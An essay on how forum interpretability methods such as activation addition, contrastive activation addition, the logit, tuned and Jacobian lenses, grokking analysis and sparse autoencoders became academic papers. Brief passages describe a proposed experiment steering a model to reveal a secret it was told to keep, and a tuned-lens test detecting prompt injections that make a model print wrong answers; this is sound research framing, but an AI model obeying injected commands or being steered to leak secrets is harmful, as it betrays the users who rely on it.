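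After these tests, the team wrote on the forum that they were more confident that steering preserves a model's abilities. In the post, they had claimed this only for "appropriately configured" additions and had admitted that some of their demonstrations probably degraded the model. The 2023 abstract on Leech's website omits these qualifications and describes control "without damaging the model's performance".

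### From goals to capabilities

The largest cut was to the speculation about goals. In the post, Turner listed three conditions for a "be helpful" vector to make a model more helpful. The model's weights must already be able to produce more helpful behavior, some direction in its activations must trigger that behavior without changing much else, and some pair of prompts must differ mainly in that direction. He thought finding the pair would be the hard part. He also described Tristan Hume's suggested experiment, in which researchers tell a model to keep a secret and then add an "I can't keep secrets" vector to make it reveal the secret. Turner estimated a 65% chance that a competent team could do this within eight months.

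By October 2024 the authors had reduced all this to one speculative sentence about the model's mixture of goals and priorities. The ICLR text on Leech's website omits even that sentence, though it still mentions that later methods might use something like a "Be helpful" vector. Most of what they cut had no experimental support, so a referee would have been right to object. But the secret-keeping experiment would have tested whether steering can change more than a text's topic and tone, which none of the paper's benchmarks test.

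Instead of goals, Turner and colleagues now motivated steering with the "elicitation overhang", the abilities that models have but people don't know how to bring out. They imagine a model trained on eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. It may have the abilities needed to write eloquent mathematics, but its training data contained none, so it will correctly assign such text a very low probability, and there may be no prompt that produces it. Steering might activate both abilities at once.

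The argument is clever, but the authors never test it. Their experiments measure topic, sentiment and toxicity, and they acknowledge that they haven't examined the effect on reasoning. They replaced one speculation with another that machine learning referees would find more familiar, which changes the presentation but adds no evidence. The paper now opens with an argument about bringing out more capabilities, which is odd for this project because people on the forums had worried that publishing interpretability research would advance AI capabilities.

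Their treatment of earlier research improved more clearly. The post had a short summary near the top and a full review in an appendix, and some readers complained that they couldn't tell how the work differed from other people's. The ICLR version puts the review before the method and includes a table that sorts methods by whether they change weights or activations and by how they find the change. ActAdd shares a cell in that table with Li's inference-time intervention. On the forum, the team had claimed to be the first to steer a language model this way without optimisation, but the paper credits Li's group with independently developing a similar method. It also explains that Li's method needs dozens of examples and adds the same vector at every position, while ActAdd can work from two prompts and changes only some positions.

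### How a state-of-the-art result disappeared

In the October 2024 abstract, the authors claimed state-of-the-art results in detoxification (getting a model to write less abusive text) and in continuing a negative film review in a positive tone.

The sentiment claim depended on an uneven comparison. ActAdd turned negative reviews positive 66.9% of the time on LLaMA-3, a model Meta released in 2024. Its best rival, PreADD, which uses an extra prompt to adjust the probabilities of the next token, succeeded 62.4% of the time, but on OPT, a Meta model from 2022. On OPT, ActAdd succeeded 56.4% of the time. The rivals' results also came from an earlier paper that used different settings for generating text. ActAdd did worse at turning positive reviews negative, succeeding at most 43.2% of the time, compared with 63.1% for PreADD.

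The later ICLR version compares the methods on the same LLaMA-3 model. It measures toxicity on 2,000 examples from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of text openings, and on /pol/, a dataset named after a notoriously abusive message board. Perspective, an automatic service, scores the output for toxicity. "Disfluency" is the output's perplexity under another language model, so lower numbers are better in every column.

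| Method | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Disfluency | Toxicity, /pol/ | Disfluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | .127 | 16.0 | .323 | 19.3 |
| ActAdd | .101 | 20.4 | .305 | 48.0 |
| PreADD | .099 | 16.7 | .234 | 19.3 |
| Language model arithmetic with a classifier | .090 | 16.1 | .205 | 18.7 |

Language model arithmetic, by Dekoninck and colleagues, combines the outputs of several models by formula. With a classifier added, it had the lowest toxicity on both datasets, reducing it by 29% on RealToxicityPrompts and 37% on /pol/. ActAdd reduced toxicity by 20% on RealToxicityPrompts and 6% on /pol/, where it also made the text about two and a half times as disfluent.

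ActAdd did better on sentiment. It turned positive reviews negative 39.5% of the time and negative reviews positive 34.9% of the time, compared with about 20% without steering. Prompting, the alternative that matters for most users, succeeded 26.5% and 24.6% of the time. But the best method reached 47.1% and 45.9%, and ActAdd again made the text less fluent.

The new abstract includes the sentence "While ActAdd does not achieve SOTA, we explore its benefits and drawbacks". It also says that steering "sometimes" preserves performance on other tasks, a qualifier missing from the October abstract. The authors missed at least one sentence in the discussion, which still suggests that steering can redirect a model "without damaging general performance". This is hard to reconcile with a disfluency of 48.0.

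Turner and colleagues explain that ActAdd had initially seemed to be state of the art, but that stronger methods had since come out and the /pol/ tests showed it didn't reliably perform best. The point about stronger methods is not very convincing. Dekoninck and colleagues had posted their preprint in November 2023, almost a year before the October 2024 abstract. PreADD was already in the October comparison, and it now had lower toxicity than ActAdd on both datasets. Running the methods on the same model probably mattered more than the arrival of new ones.

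ICLR's referees may have asked for that comparison, but a commenter on the GPT-2-XL post had raised the issue long before. In May 2023, the commenter asked whether the method gave up performance for efficiency, and remarked that such comparisons "would probably be demanded" at a machine learning venue. The authors eventually added the comparison, which corrected their main claim and improved the evidence more than any other change between the post and the final paper.

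The changes don't seem to have got the paper accepted. The October version thanks an ICML referee, but ICML can't have accepted the paper, because it was later submitted to ICLR. Leech's website still lists the ICLR version as a preprint and mentions no acceptance, so ICLR probably rejected it or the authors withdrew it. Saying in the abstract that the method isn't the best probably didn't help, regardless of ICLR's instructions to referees.

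### Contrastive Activation Addition

The method reached a conference in a modified form, Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which grew out of Nina Panickssery's forum posts on sycophancy in the summer of 2023. The team had quoted Julian Schulz's explanation of the algebraic value-editing conjecture in the GPT-2-XL post, and he was later one of Turner's co-authors on the CAA paper.

The words "Love" and "Hate" also differ in ways that have nothing to do with affection, and ActAdd's vector includes those differences too. In CAA, the researchers collect many pairs of examples. Both members of a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with an answer that shows the behaviour, such as making up a fact, and the other with an answer that doesn't. The researchers record the activations at the answer and average the differences over all *N* pairs:

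*v* = (1/*N*) × sum of (*h*₊ − *h*₋) over all pairs

Quirks of individual questions tend to cancel out, leaving what the pairs have in common. The researchers then multiply *v* by a coefficient and add the result at every position after the user's prompt, whereas ActAdd usually changes only the first few positions of the prompt. A negative coefficient reduces the behaviour.

The forum team already planned to try averaging steering vectors to "wash out extra noise", but a footnote to the GPT-2-XL post said they hadn't yet done so. Researchers who steer image generators had been averaging vectors for years, and the post discussed one example, a "smile vector" from 2016.

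Rimsky and colleagues tested CAA on Llama 2 Chat, using multiple-choice questions and open-ended conversation. They compared it with finetuning and with system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a chatbot before a conversation starts. CAA changed behaviour even when combined with these methods, and it reduced the model's abilities only slightly. This was a more useful test than getting GPT-2-XL to mention weddings, because developers rely on finetuning and system prompts to control real products.

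The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL in 2024. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that ACL had opened a main-conference track for interpretability and analysis in 2020. This made it a sensible choice, since it had referees who knew the subject.

CAA's success makes it less likely that forum researchers had to hide their interest in alignment to get past referees. CAA studied behaviours that alignment researchers worry about, such as making things up. ActAdd had moved its emphasis from goals to capabilities, but this apparently didn't help. Two papers sent to different conferences can't settle the matter. The simplest explanation for the different outcomes is that CAA was a better method with stronger results.

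Averaging many pairs reduces the noise in ActAdd's vectors but does not remove the damage to fluency. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, a workshop paper, Hao et al. (2025) found that contrastive steering was reliable only on inputs similar to the ones the vectors came from, and that using more than about 80 samples brought little further benefit. The vectors also increased perplexity overall, though less in larger models, and adversarial inputs could reverse the intended effect.

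### What forum readers could see

The main text of the GPT-2-XL post includes a section on additions that don't work. The team tried to make the model follow the word "goose" with "aaaahhhh", but got a passage about geese in New York's parks that soon degenerated into threats and "heeee-oh". An anger vector with a coefficient of 2,000 left the text readable, while a wedding vector with a coefficient of 100 ruined it, and the team wrote that they didn't know why. By October 2024 they had moved the failed vectors to a table in an appendix, where they also kept an account of how they had chosen their examples.

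Forum readers could also see where the team had guessed wrong. Turner was 75% confident that adding only some of a steering vector's 1,600 numbers wouldn't work, because he expected half a vector to point in a very different direction from the whole. It worked rather well. For one prompt, adding the first 70% of the numbers produced more words about weddings than adding all of them.

A commenter who uses high-dimensional geometry at work explained why Turner's expectation was wrong. Suppose the numbers in a vector are of roughly similar size and you keep a share *s* of them, setting the rest to zero. The angle *θ* between the old vector and the new one is then given by:

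cos *θ* = √*s*

If you keep half of the numbers in a vector, the result is at a 45-degree angle to the original. (The commenter said 60, but had worked it out mentally and warned that it might be wrong.) Two random vectors with 1,600 numbers are almost always nearly perpendicular, so half a "wedding" vector is still much closer to "wedding" than to any unrelated idea. This doesn't explain why 70% of the vector worked better than all of it, and the team had no good explanation either. The puzzle does not appear in the ICLR text.

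The comments also contained an early replication. One reader got the method running on a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters and reported that the love and hate vector worked but that others, such as Rome and Paris, didn't. From this informal test, readers could learn that the method was less dependable than the best examples suggested, well over a year before the authors put "does not achieve SOTA" in their abstract.

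## Why did the "logit lens" keep its forum name?

Turner's team spent well over a year turning a forum post into a paper. Nostalgebraist never wrote a paper about the logit lens, although a commenter suggested early on that it could become one. Other researchers adopted the method, changed how it works, explained it in academic terms and showed that some of the original observations hold for GPT-2 but not for other models. They kept the name, and researchers at Anthropic also used the word "lens" for a new version they published in July 2026.

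### What nostalgebraist saw in GPT-2

*interpreting GPT* is mostly about the largest version of GPT-2, the 48-layer model that Turner's team later steered, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Nostalgebraist took the 1,600 numbers at a position in the middle of the network and treated them as the model treats its final ones, rescaling them and multiplying them by the unembedding matrix *U*:

*p* = softmax(norm(*h*) *U*)

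Here *h* is the residual stream vector after the chosen layer, "norm" is the rescaling, and *p* is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

Nobody could be sure in advance that this would produce readable text, because OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to make good predictions after layer 48, not after layer 20. Nostalgebraist pointed out that a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still carry out the same computation, but *U* would then turn the middle vectors into gibberish. Nostalgebraist gave two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer only adds to the existing vector, so the format tends to stay the same. The usual training procedure also penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

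One test text was the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top guess in some middle layers was "oreceptor", which later layers corrected to "oregressive". After "model with 175", the top guess changed from "million" to a comma and never became the right answer, "billion". In general, the early layers gave nonsense or a word of roughly the right kind. The guesses then improved and were often fairly good long before the last layer.

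In another example, the text begins "Sometimes, when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter", and then continues "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" as the next word, but in the logit lens the word ranked low at the final position until the last few layers. The model must have kept it somewhere to copy it. Nostalgebraist later checked the position of the first "plasma" and found that the word stayed unusually prominent at that position, so later layers may have retrieved it from there.

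The name "logit lens" allows for gaps in what the method shows. Nostalgebraist called it a "lens" because it was one way of extracting information from the activations, and said it showed "some of what is going on, not all of it".

In the post, nostalgebraist also speculated that GPT-2 mostly "thinks in predictive space", immediately turning each word into a guess about the next one, because the input seemed to vanish after the first layer. Two readers suggested comparing the layers with the input as well as the final output. This made the jump after the first layer look much smaller, and nostalgebraist added the new plots to the post.

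### A new notebook in May 2021

Nostalgebraist had published the post with an online notebook of code that readers could run. In May 2021 they released another notebook, which applied the lens to models with between 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters, including GPT-Neo, an open model with a design similar to GPT-3's. They also examined the attention and feedforward parts of each layer separately, and tried a variant of the decoder that they said "dramatically helps with interpreting some models".

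This variant skips the layers in between but keeps the last one. It runs the middle vector through the model's final layer, adds the result to the vector as usual, and then multiplies by *U*. This should help if the final layer converts the vector into the format that *U* needs.

The notebook anticipated later work in one important respect, because nostalgebraist had found that the original lens fails on some models and that the middle vector may need some correction before it reaches *U*. The variant takes this correction from the model's own last layer, without any training, but that layer doesn't normally receive vectors from so much earlier in the network.

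A reader of the 2020 post had come closer to that part of the solution by suggesting training a separate linear model for each layer, but they wanted to use the activations to reconstruct the input rather than to estimate the language model's final prediction.

### The tuned lens

In March 2023, a group led by Nora Belrose of the open-source research organisation EleutherAI combined the two ideas in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023). The paper first showed that the logit lens could fail badly. On the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, even the 2021 variant produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens often returned the word the model had just read. Nostalgebraist's finding that GPT-2's early layers "almost never look like the input" therefore did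 not hold for transformers in general.

The logit lens was also biased. Belrose and colleagues averaged its probabilities over a large amount of text and found that it consistently gave some tokens higher probabilities than the final layer did. They measured the difference by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was about 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo, but only 0.0068 bits between the final predictions of two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other.

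This bias undermines the idea that the lens shows what GPT "believes" after each step, as nostalgebraist had written (with the quotation marks). A rational person's beliefs shouldn't change in a direction that others can predict. But if you know that the middle layers always give too little probability to certain tokens, you can bet on those tokens and expect to win. Belrose and colleagues supported this argument by citing a 2007 piece by Yudkowsky alongside classic academic work on probability and betting.

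The logit lens can misread a middle layer. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and *U* uses the first as the score for "cat" and the second as the score for "dog". Ignoring the rescaling step, a middle vector of (3, 1) gives "cat" a probability of 88%. Another model might store the same information in the opposite order and swap the numbers in its last layer. Its middle vector would be (1, 3), so the logit lens would give "dog" 88% even though the model will predict "cat".

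The later layers might also add the same amount, say (0, 4), whatever the text. A middle vector of (3, 1) would become (3, 5), and the model would predict "dog". The logit lens leaves out everything the later layers add, including this constant, so it would give "cat".

The tuned lens corrects both errors with a matrix *A* and a vector *b*, which are different for each layer:

*p* = softmax(norm(*Ah* + *b*) *U*)

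In the example, *A* would swap the two numbers back and *b* would add the missing (0, 4). In a real model, nobody knows the right values, so Belrose and colleagues found them by training. They left the model unchanged and adjusted *A* and *b* until the lens's distribution was as close as possible to the model's final one, again measured by KL divergence. They didn't train the lens to predict the actual next word, because it might then have learned things about language that the model hadn't.

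Training took 250 steps of about 260,000 tokens each, and a full set of lenses takes less than an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors. For the largest GPT-2, *A* has 1,600 × 1,600 numbers, or about 2.6 million, compared with about 80 million in an unembedding matrix. When the team tried training a new unembedding matrix for each layer instead, it took longer and often gave worse predictions.

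### Did the tuned lens work better?

Belrose and colleagues tested models with up to 20 billion parameters, and the tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens throughout. This is encouraging but not surprising, since they trained the tuned lens to match the model's output and the logit lens has no training.

The team also tested whether the lens relies on the same information as the model. They searched for the directions in the residual stream that most affected the lens's output, then erased those directions from the model's activations and measured how much its predictions changed. At layer 18 of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. So, at least in that layer, the lens wasn't just picking up patterns that the model ignores.

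The team also tried to detect prompt injections, hidden instructions that make a model ignore its user's request. They gave Pythia 12B nine sets of multiple-choice questions, with and without an added command to print a wrong answer. For each question, they recorded how the probabilities of the answers changed from layer to layer, then used a standard algorithm to flag unusual patterns. The tuned lens scored 0.98 or more on five of the nine sets, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

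However, an older method that uses only one middle layer scored 1.00 on the same five sets and did much better than the tuned lens on one of the others. The tuned lens clearly beat it only on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions. The experiment shows that middle-layer predictions contain useful information, but it isn't a strong reason to use this detector.

The tuned lens was better than the logit lens at estimating how hard a question is. The team counted how many layers Pythia needed to reach its final answer, and compared this with how long it had taken to learn that answer during training. The correlation was stronger with the tuned lens on 8 of 11 tasks. On one task, recognising whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was −0.34 with the logit lens and 0.585 with the tuned lens.

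### How the paper translated the forum idea

Belrose and colleagues open their abstract with "iterative inference", a 2017 academic term for the idea that each layer slightly improves a guess. Nostalgebraist had observed the same thing in GPT-2, where the later layers seemed to be refining earlier guesses. The academic term let Belrose and colleagues present this observation as part of a line of research that referees would recognise.

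They classify the logit lens as an "early exiting" technique. Early exiting originally meant stopping a model partway through, once its answer is clear, to save computing time. The calculation is similar, but someone using the logit lens wants to see the provisional answer and usually lets the model finish.

The tuned lens is an "affine probe". A probe is a small model that researchers train to read information from a network's activations, and "affine" means that it multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant. Anyone who knows these terms can understand the method without having heard of LessWrong. Turner's team had also explained its own post in academic terms, but Belrose and colleagues kept the forum name when they did this for the logit lens. Right after the sentence about the "affine probe", the abstract introduces the tuned lens as a refinement of the "logit lens".

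### "Vocabulary space" and "embedding space"

Academics had already been making similar calculations under other names. A few months before nostalgebraist's post, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, applied a model's output layer to its earlier layers. Their model, BERT, learns by filling in missing words, so the output layer mostly reproduced the input sentence rather than guessing the next word. For most of the models they tried, the middle layers recovered more than 80% of the tokens. They gave the approach the accurate but unmemorable name "probing by output layer".

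Mor Geva, a language-processing researcher, and several colleagues then arrived at the calculation while studying what feedforward networks contribute to a prediction. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), a paper led by Geva, treats each network as a kind of database. Its "keys" respond to patterns in the text, and each key has a "value", a fixed vector that the network adds to the residual stream when the pattern occurs. The paper proposes that each value vector represents the tokens likely to follow its pattern.

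Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, extended this to all layers. Their formula for reading a prediction from the middle of a model is the logit lens without the rescaling step, and they credit the formula to the earlier paper. They also multiplied value vectors by the output matrix to see which tokens each one promotes. For one vector in GPT-2, the top tokens included "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi".

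Graduate students looked for common themes in the top 30 tokens of 120 such vectors. About 37% of the tokens belonged to a recognisable concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. This suggests the method finds something real, although most of the tokens fitted no concept. Geva and colleagues also used it to pick ten vectors associated with safe or polite words. When they strengthened these vectors, the share of GPT-2's continuations that counted as toxic fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though perplexity rose somewhat.

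Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the same idea to all of a model's weights, including those in the attention layers. Weights don't depend on the input, so the researchers could interpret them without running the model on any text. They also used the vocabulary to transfer an ability from one model to another. They converted the weights of a model that could classify film reviews into scores for words, then converted these scores into the format of another model that had never learned the task. In 30% of cases, the combined model classified reviews with an accuracy of around 70% without further training.

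None of these descriptions replaced "logit lens". Dar and colleagues cite nostalgebraist's post in a footnote, so ignorance of the forum can't be the whole explanation. They and Geva's team were mostly interested in weights, and reading the activations was just a step towards studying them, so they had little reason to name it. "Projecting hidden states into the vocabulary space" describes the method clearly, but it belongs in a methods section rather than a title.

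The term "embedding space" was also confusing. Dar and colleagues used it for the space with one dimension for each word in the vocabulary (50,257 in GPT-2), but nostalgebraist had used it for the model's internal space, which has 1,600 dimensions in GPT-2. A researcher who said they had "projected a vector into embedding space" could therefore mean either of two opposite operations.

By 2023, the forum name also covered the academic work. Belrose and colleagues list the papers by Geva's and Dar's teams among the uses of the logit lens, although neither team had described its own work that way.

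### Why the name lasted

"Logit lens" is a short noun phrase, so it's easy to write about applying a logit lens, building a better one or criticizing its bias. The same sentences would be awkward with "probing by output layer". The name is only partly descriptive, since a newcomer could guess that the method involves looking at logits, but not that it applies the final matrix to a middle layer.

The name also doesn't imply that the model wants or knows anything, unlike "algebraic value editing". In 2023, Belrose and colleagues could therefore argue against reading the logit lens's output as a series of changing beliefs without contradicting the method's name. If nostalgebraist had called it "belief reading", Belrose and colleagues would probably have needed a new name for their own version. Neutrality meant that nobody had a reason to drop "logit lens", but it doesn't explain why people chose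 the name, since hardly anyone uses "probing by output layer", which was equally neutral.

Several other descriptions of the logit lens existed, one of them older than the forum post, but none worked well as a name for reading predictions from activations. "Early exiting" was convenient, but it already meant something else.

Tools and tutorials also helped keep the name in use. Readers could run the first notebook on the day they read the post, and LessWrong lists nearly 20 posts that linked to it before the tuned lens came out, including one called "logit lens redux", a reading list by Neel Nanda and a collection of open problems for beginners. People who learned interpretability on the forum therefore learned the name along with the method. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues released a code library with pretrained lenses for popular models. But the name's popularity on the forum doesn't explain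 why academics accepted it, since Geva's and Dar's teams weren't using it in 2022.

The most important reason may be that nostalgebraist never tried to publish the method. Turner's team had chosen the name "algebraic value editing" themselves and could change it while preparing their work for a new audience. Other researchers could have renamed the logit lens, but that might have looked like taking credit for someone else's idea. The old name was also useful to Belrose and colleagues, who wanted to show that they had improved on a known method. Anyone who had heard of the logit lens could see this from the name "tuned lens".

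Activation addition also kept its name once other people began to build on it. Rimsky and colleagues only added the word "contrastive". A method's name may be most likely to change while its inventors are still writing it up, and much less likely after others have started using the method for comparison.

### The Jacobian lens

The latest version comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026). In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they wanted to find concepts that a model uses in its reasoning but doesn't necessarily write down. The tuned lens isn't well suited to this, because it is trained to reach the final answer as early as possible.

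Their "Jacobian lens", or J-lens, uses a different correction. Suppose you change one of the numbers in a middle layer's vector very slightly. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vector, both at the same position and at later ones. A table of all these effects, with a row for each number in the final vector and a column for each number in the middle one, is called a Jacobian matrix. Gurnee and colleagues computed such tables for 1,000 short texts and averaged them:

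*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer, position *t*′) / ∂*h*(middle layer, position *t*), for all *t*′ ≥ *t*

*p* = softmax(norm(*Jh*) *U*)

The average covers all texts and pairs of positions. It leaves out how a particular text uses a concept and keeps an activation's general tendency to make the model say a certain word, now or later. The correction is meant to solve the problem in the cat and dog example, where the middle layers store information in a different format from the last layer.

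| Method | What goes into the rescaling step and *U* | Where the correction comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens (2020) | *h* | There is none |
| Nostalgebraist's variant (2021) | *h* + the last layer's output for *h* | The model's own last layer |
| Tuned lens (2023) | *Ah* + *b* | Training to match the final prediction |
| Jacobian lens (2026) | *Jh* | Averaging the effects of small changes |

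*J-Space* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, shows the difference between the logit lens and the J-lens on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". To continue with "eight legs", the model has to identify the animal as a spider. With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21, and a word for the animal is at the top from layer 22 to 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replace it.

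Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses more systematically on six kinds of problem with a known intermediate step. The J-lens found that step most reliably on all six, although its lead over the logit lens was small on two of them. The tuned lens was the least reliable. When the model had to identify Mars to answer a question, the tuned lens's top result from layer 38 onwards was the answer, "red", and "Mars" appeared only further down its list.

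They also found that in the early layers, *A* changed almost nothing, and the tuned lens's improvement over the logit lens came entirely from *b*. Since *b* is the same for every text, the tuned lens predicted better in those layers without using any more information about the input. Low perplexity, the main evidence for the tuned lens in 2023, can therefore be misleading.

Neel Nanda reviewed the work at Anthropic's request in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* and explained why the two corrections behave so differently. A tuned lens is trained to predict what the model will represent at the end from what it represents now. If it now represents basketball, the prediction will include whatever later layers usually work out from basketball. The Jacobian measures only which outputs become more likely when the basketball representation gets slightly stronger, which is too small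 a change to set off further reasoning.

Nanda was less sure that the J-lens does better because it corrects the format. Versions of the J-lens that ignored later positions only slightly outperformed the logit lens in Anthropic's tests, so most of the measured improvement seems to come from including words the model might say later. Gurnee and colleagues did find these restricted versions more readable in earlier layers, an advantage their scores may not reflect. Nanda's team confirmed the central findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B but couldn't reproduce the results on poetry and arithmetic, perhaps because the model was weaker or the team had made mistakes.

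Anthropic's paper calls all these techniques "lens methods". It also mentions a "future lens" for reading predictions about later positions and a "backward lens" for studying how training changes a model. It still uses "vocabulary projection", but to describe what Dar and colleagues did with weights. The new name spread through software, as the old one had. Anthropic released its code, and the Hugging Face collection *jacobian lens* offers ready-made lenses for specific models. People can also explore these lenses on the website Neuronpedia.

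### A failed test on GPT-2

One LessWrong user, who was new to the field, did not find the J-lens to be an improvement when they tried it on the two smallest versions of GPT-2. At each layer, they checked how highly each lens ranked the model's final prediction. The J-lens ranked it higher than the logit lens did at none of the 11 layers they tested in the small version. In the medium version it did so at 1 of 23, with a typical rank of 221 against 220. Computing *J* from 150 texts instead of 30 made no real difference.

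In Anthropic's paper, Gurnee and colleagues already report that the J-lens is the worst of the three lenses at matching a model's next token, and call this "a feature rather than a defect". They designed it to find concepts like "spider" in the example above, where the next token is something else, so a test that counts only the next token will give the lens a lower score for finding them.

The user had also checked tokens up to five places further on, where a lens built to include later words ought to do better. It did worse there too, and in the medium version the gap grew with distance. This result is harder to explain away, but it doesn't directly test Anthropic's claim, because an unspoken concept may never appear in the text and the user didn't try problems with a known intermediate step. Gurnee and colleagues had mainly studied much larger models, and said they didn't know whether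 small ones have the same internal structure.

The logit lens is also unusually hard to beat on GPT-2. Nostalgebraist discovered the method on that family of models, and Belrose and colleagues, who found many failures on other models, agreed that it works reasonably well there. Researchers can still use the 2020 formula to see which word GPT-2 is about to predict.

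## Were other forum methods renamed?

Besides activation addition and the logit lens, four ideas from the forum made it into academic papers or at least drew academic attention. In some cases the people who wrote the post also wrote the paper, while in others outsiders took up the work and were free to rename it.

### Grokking: from "phase changes" to "progress measures"

"Grokking" was never a forum term. Researchers at OpenAI had already used it for networks that go suddenly from memorising to generalising when *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, August 2022) explained what one such network had learned.

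The network is a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right but did very poorly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it got nearly all of the other pairs right too.

Nanda found that the network adds by rotation. It treats each number as an angle, like the hours on a clock face with 113 hours. Turning by *a* and then by *b* gives the angle for *a* + *b*, and going past the top of the clock takes care of the remainder. For each possible answer *c*, the network turns back by *c* and checks how close it is to where it started. Leaving out some constants, the formula is:

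score for *c* = sum of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113) over five values of *k*

For the right answer, every cosine is 1. The network needs several values of *k* because one isn't enough to separate the right answer from the wrong ones. With *k* = 14, an answer that is off by 8 gets 0.998, but with *k* = 35, the same answer gets −0.990. Adding the five cosines gives the right answer a much higher total than the wrong ones.

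Nanda's "most important claim" in the post was that grokking is closely related to phase changes, which are sudden improvements in some ability during training. The parts of a circuit like this one are only useful together, so training strengthens them slowly at first and then faster and faster. Nanda produced grokking in other simple tasks, such as five-digit addition with 700 training examples, by limiting the data and penalising large weights. The post also speculated that phase changes are everywhere, and that large models only seem to improve smoothly because they go through so many small ones.

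The conference version has a different headline. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used the same network to look for "progress measures", quantities that change smoothly before a sudden jump and are causally linked to it. They took the term from a 2022 paper by Barak and colleagues. Their two main measures are:

- **Restricted loss:** the network's error if it can use only the five values of *k* in the formula.
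- **Excluded loss:** its error on the training data if it can use everything except those five.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorises. From then until about pass 9,400, its ordinary error on both old and new sums hardly changes, but the excluded loss rises. The network must therefore be relying more and more on rotation, even though its answers to new sums are still bad. Over the next 4,600 passes, the penalty on large weights removes the memorised answers, and the error on new sums suddenly drops.

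The evidence for this account is unusually strong for interpretability research. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the five key frequencies in the finished network's output, its error fell by 70%. When they instead removed the ten directions the network uses for these frequencies, it did worse than giving every answer the same probability.

Nanda's post was mainly about a sudden change, but it already reported that the circuits "develop smoothly" long before the network does well on new sums. The paper puts this smooth development first, and its abstract describes grokking as gradual "rather than being a sudden shift".

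In their statement of contributions, they credit the "progress measure frame" to Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley academic who joined for the paper. The new framing therefore came from a co-author, and there is no sign that a referee had any part in it. It also had some precedent on the forum, where Nanda told a reader under the post that he had "a lot of progress measures". The paper explains that such measures would help people understand and predict abrupt jumps in what models can do, but not why the authors preferred this theme to phase changes, which they still discuss under that name.

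Nanda later reviewed *A mechanistic interpretability analysis of grokking* and said that publication had made the writing, ideas and experiments "much better and clearer", but had moved some of the more interesting speculation to Appendix E, a change he marked with a crying face. He found academic conventions "very tedious and irritating" and thanked Lawrence Chan for doing almost all of the work of meeting them. ICLR chose the paper for a talk, but Nanda guessed that less than half of its benefit to the field came from publishing there, and that going viral on Twitter had done more.

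At least one of the speculations probably did belong in the appendix. In the post, Nanda relied on the "lottery ticket hypothesis" to explain how a circuit gets started. This is roughly the idea that a network contains useful parts by luck before training, and that training strengthens them. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, he admitted that he hadn't properly read the original research when he wrote the first version. When he did, he found that it dealt with individual weights in a way that doesn't carry over to transformers. He still suspected that circuits form in phase transitions, but said that the paper hadn't rigorously explained why grokking is so sudden. This hunch gets much less space in the paper's main text than in the post.

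The paper's reference list leaves out the post but includes two other blog posts, so the authors can't have had a rule against citing informal sources. They may have thought of the post as an early draft, and it now has a note directing readers to the "significantly updated version".

### Sparse autoencoders and dictionary learning

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, perhaps because the model represents more features than it has neurons. In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture proposed a way to separate these features in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They called it an interim report and said it wasn't "a polished research product".

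A later forum explainer, *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* (2023), gives the example of a model that writes "prince" because its activations are 2 × "royal" + 0.5 × "male" + 3 × "young". Researchers can measure only the total, a long list of numbers. From that, they have to work out the directions for "royal", "male" and "young", and how much of each the total contains, without knowing in advance which features exist.

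A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to do this from millions of such totals. In the version that later appeared at ICLR, it works as follows:

*c* = ReLU(*Mx* + *b*)

*x̂* = *M*ᵀ*c*

loss = |*x* − *x̂*|² + *α* × (sum of the numbers in *c*)

Here *x* is the activation vector and *c* lists how strongly each feature is present. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of the matrix *M* is the direction of one feature, and *x̂* is the autoencoder's reconstruction of *x* from these directions. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes using many features at once, and *α* sets its weight.

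The Conjecture team tested the idea on artificial data with twice as many features as dimensions. They had made up the features, so they could check whether the autoencoder found them, and to their "slight surprise" it did. It still worked when it had room for several times more features than the data contained. On a small language model, the results looked so different that they couldn't tell whether it had worked. They published anyway, so that others could start using the method.

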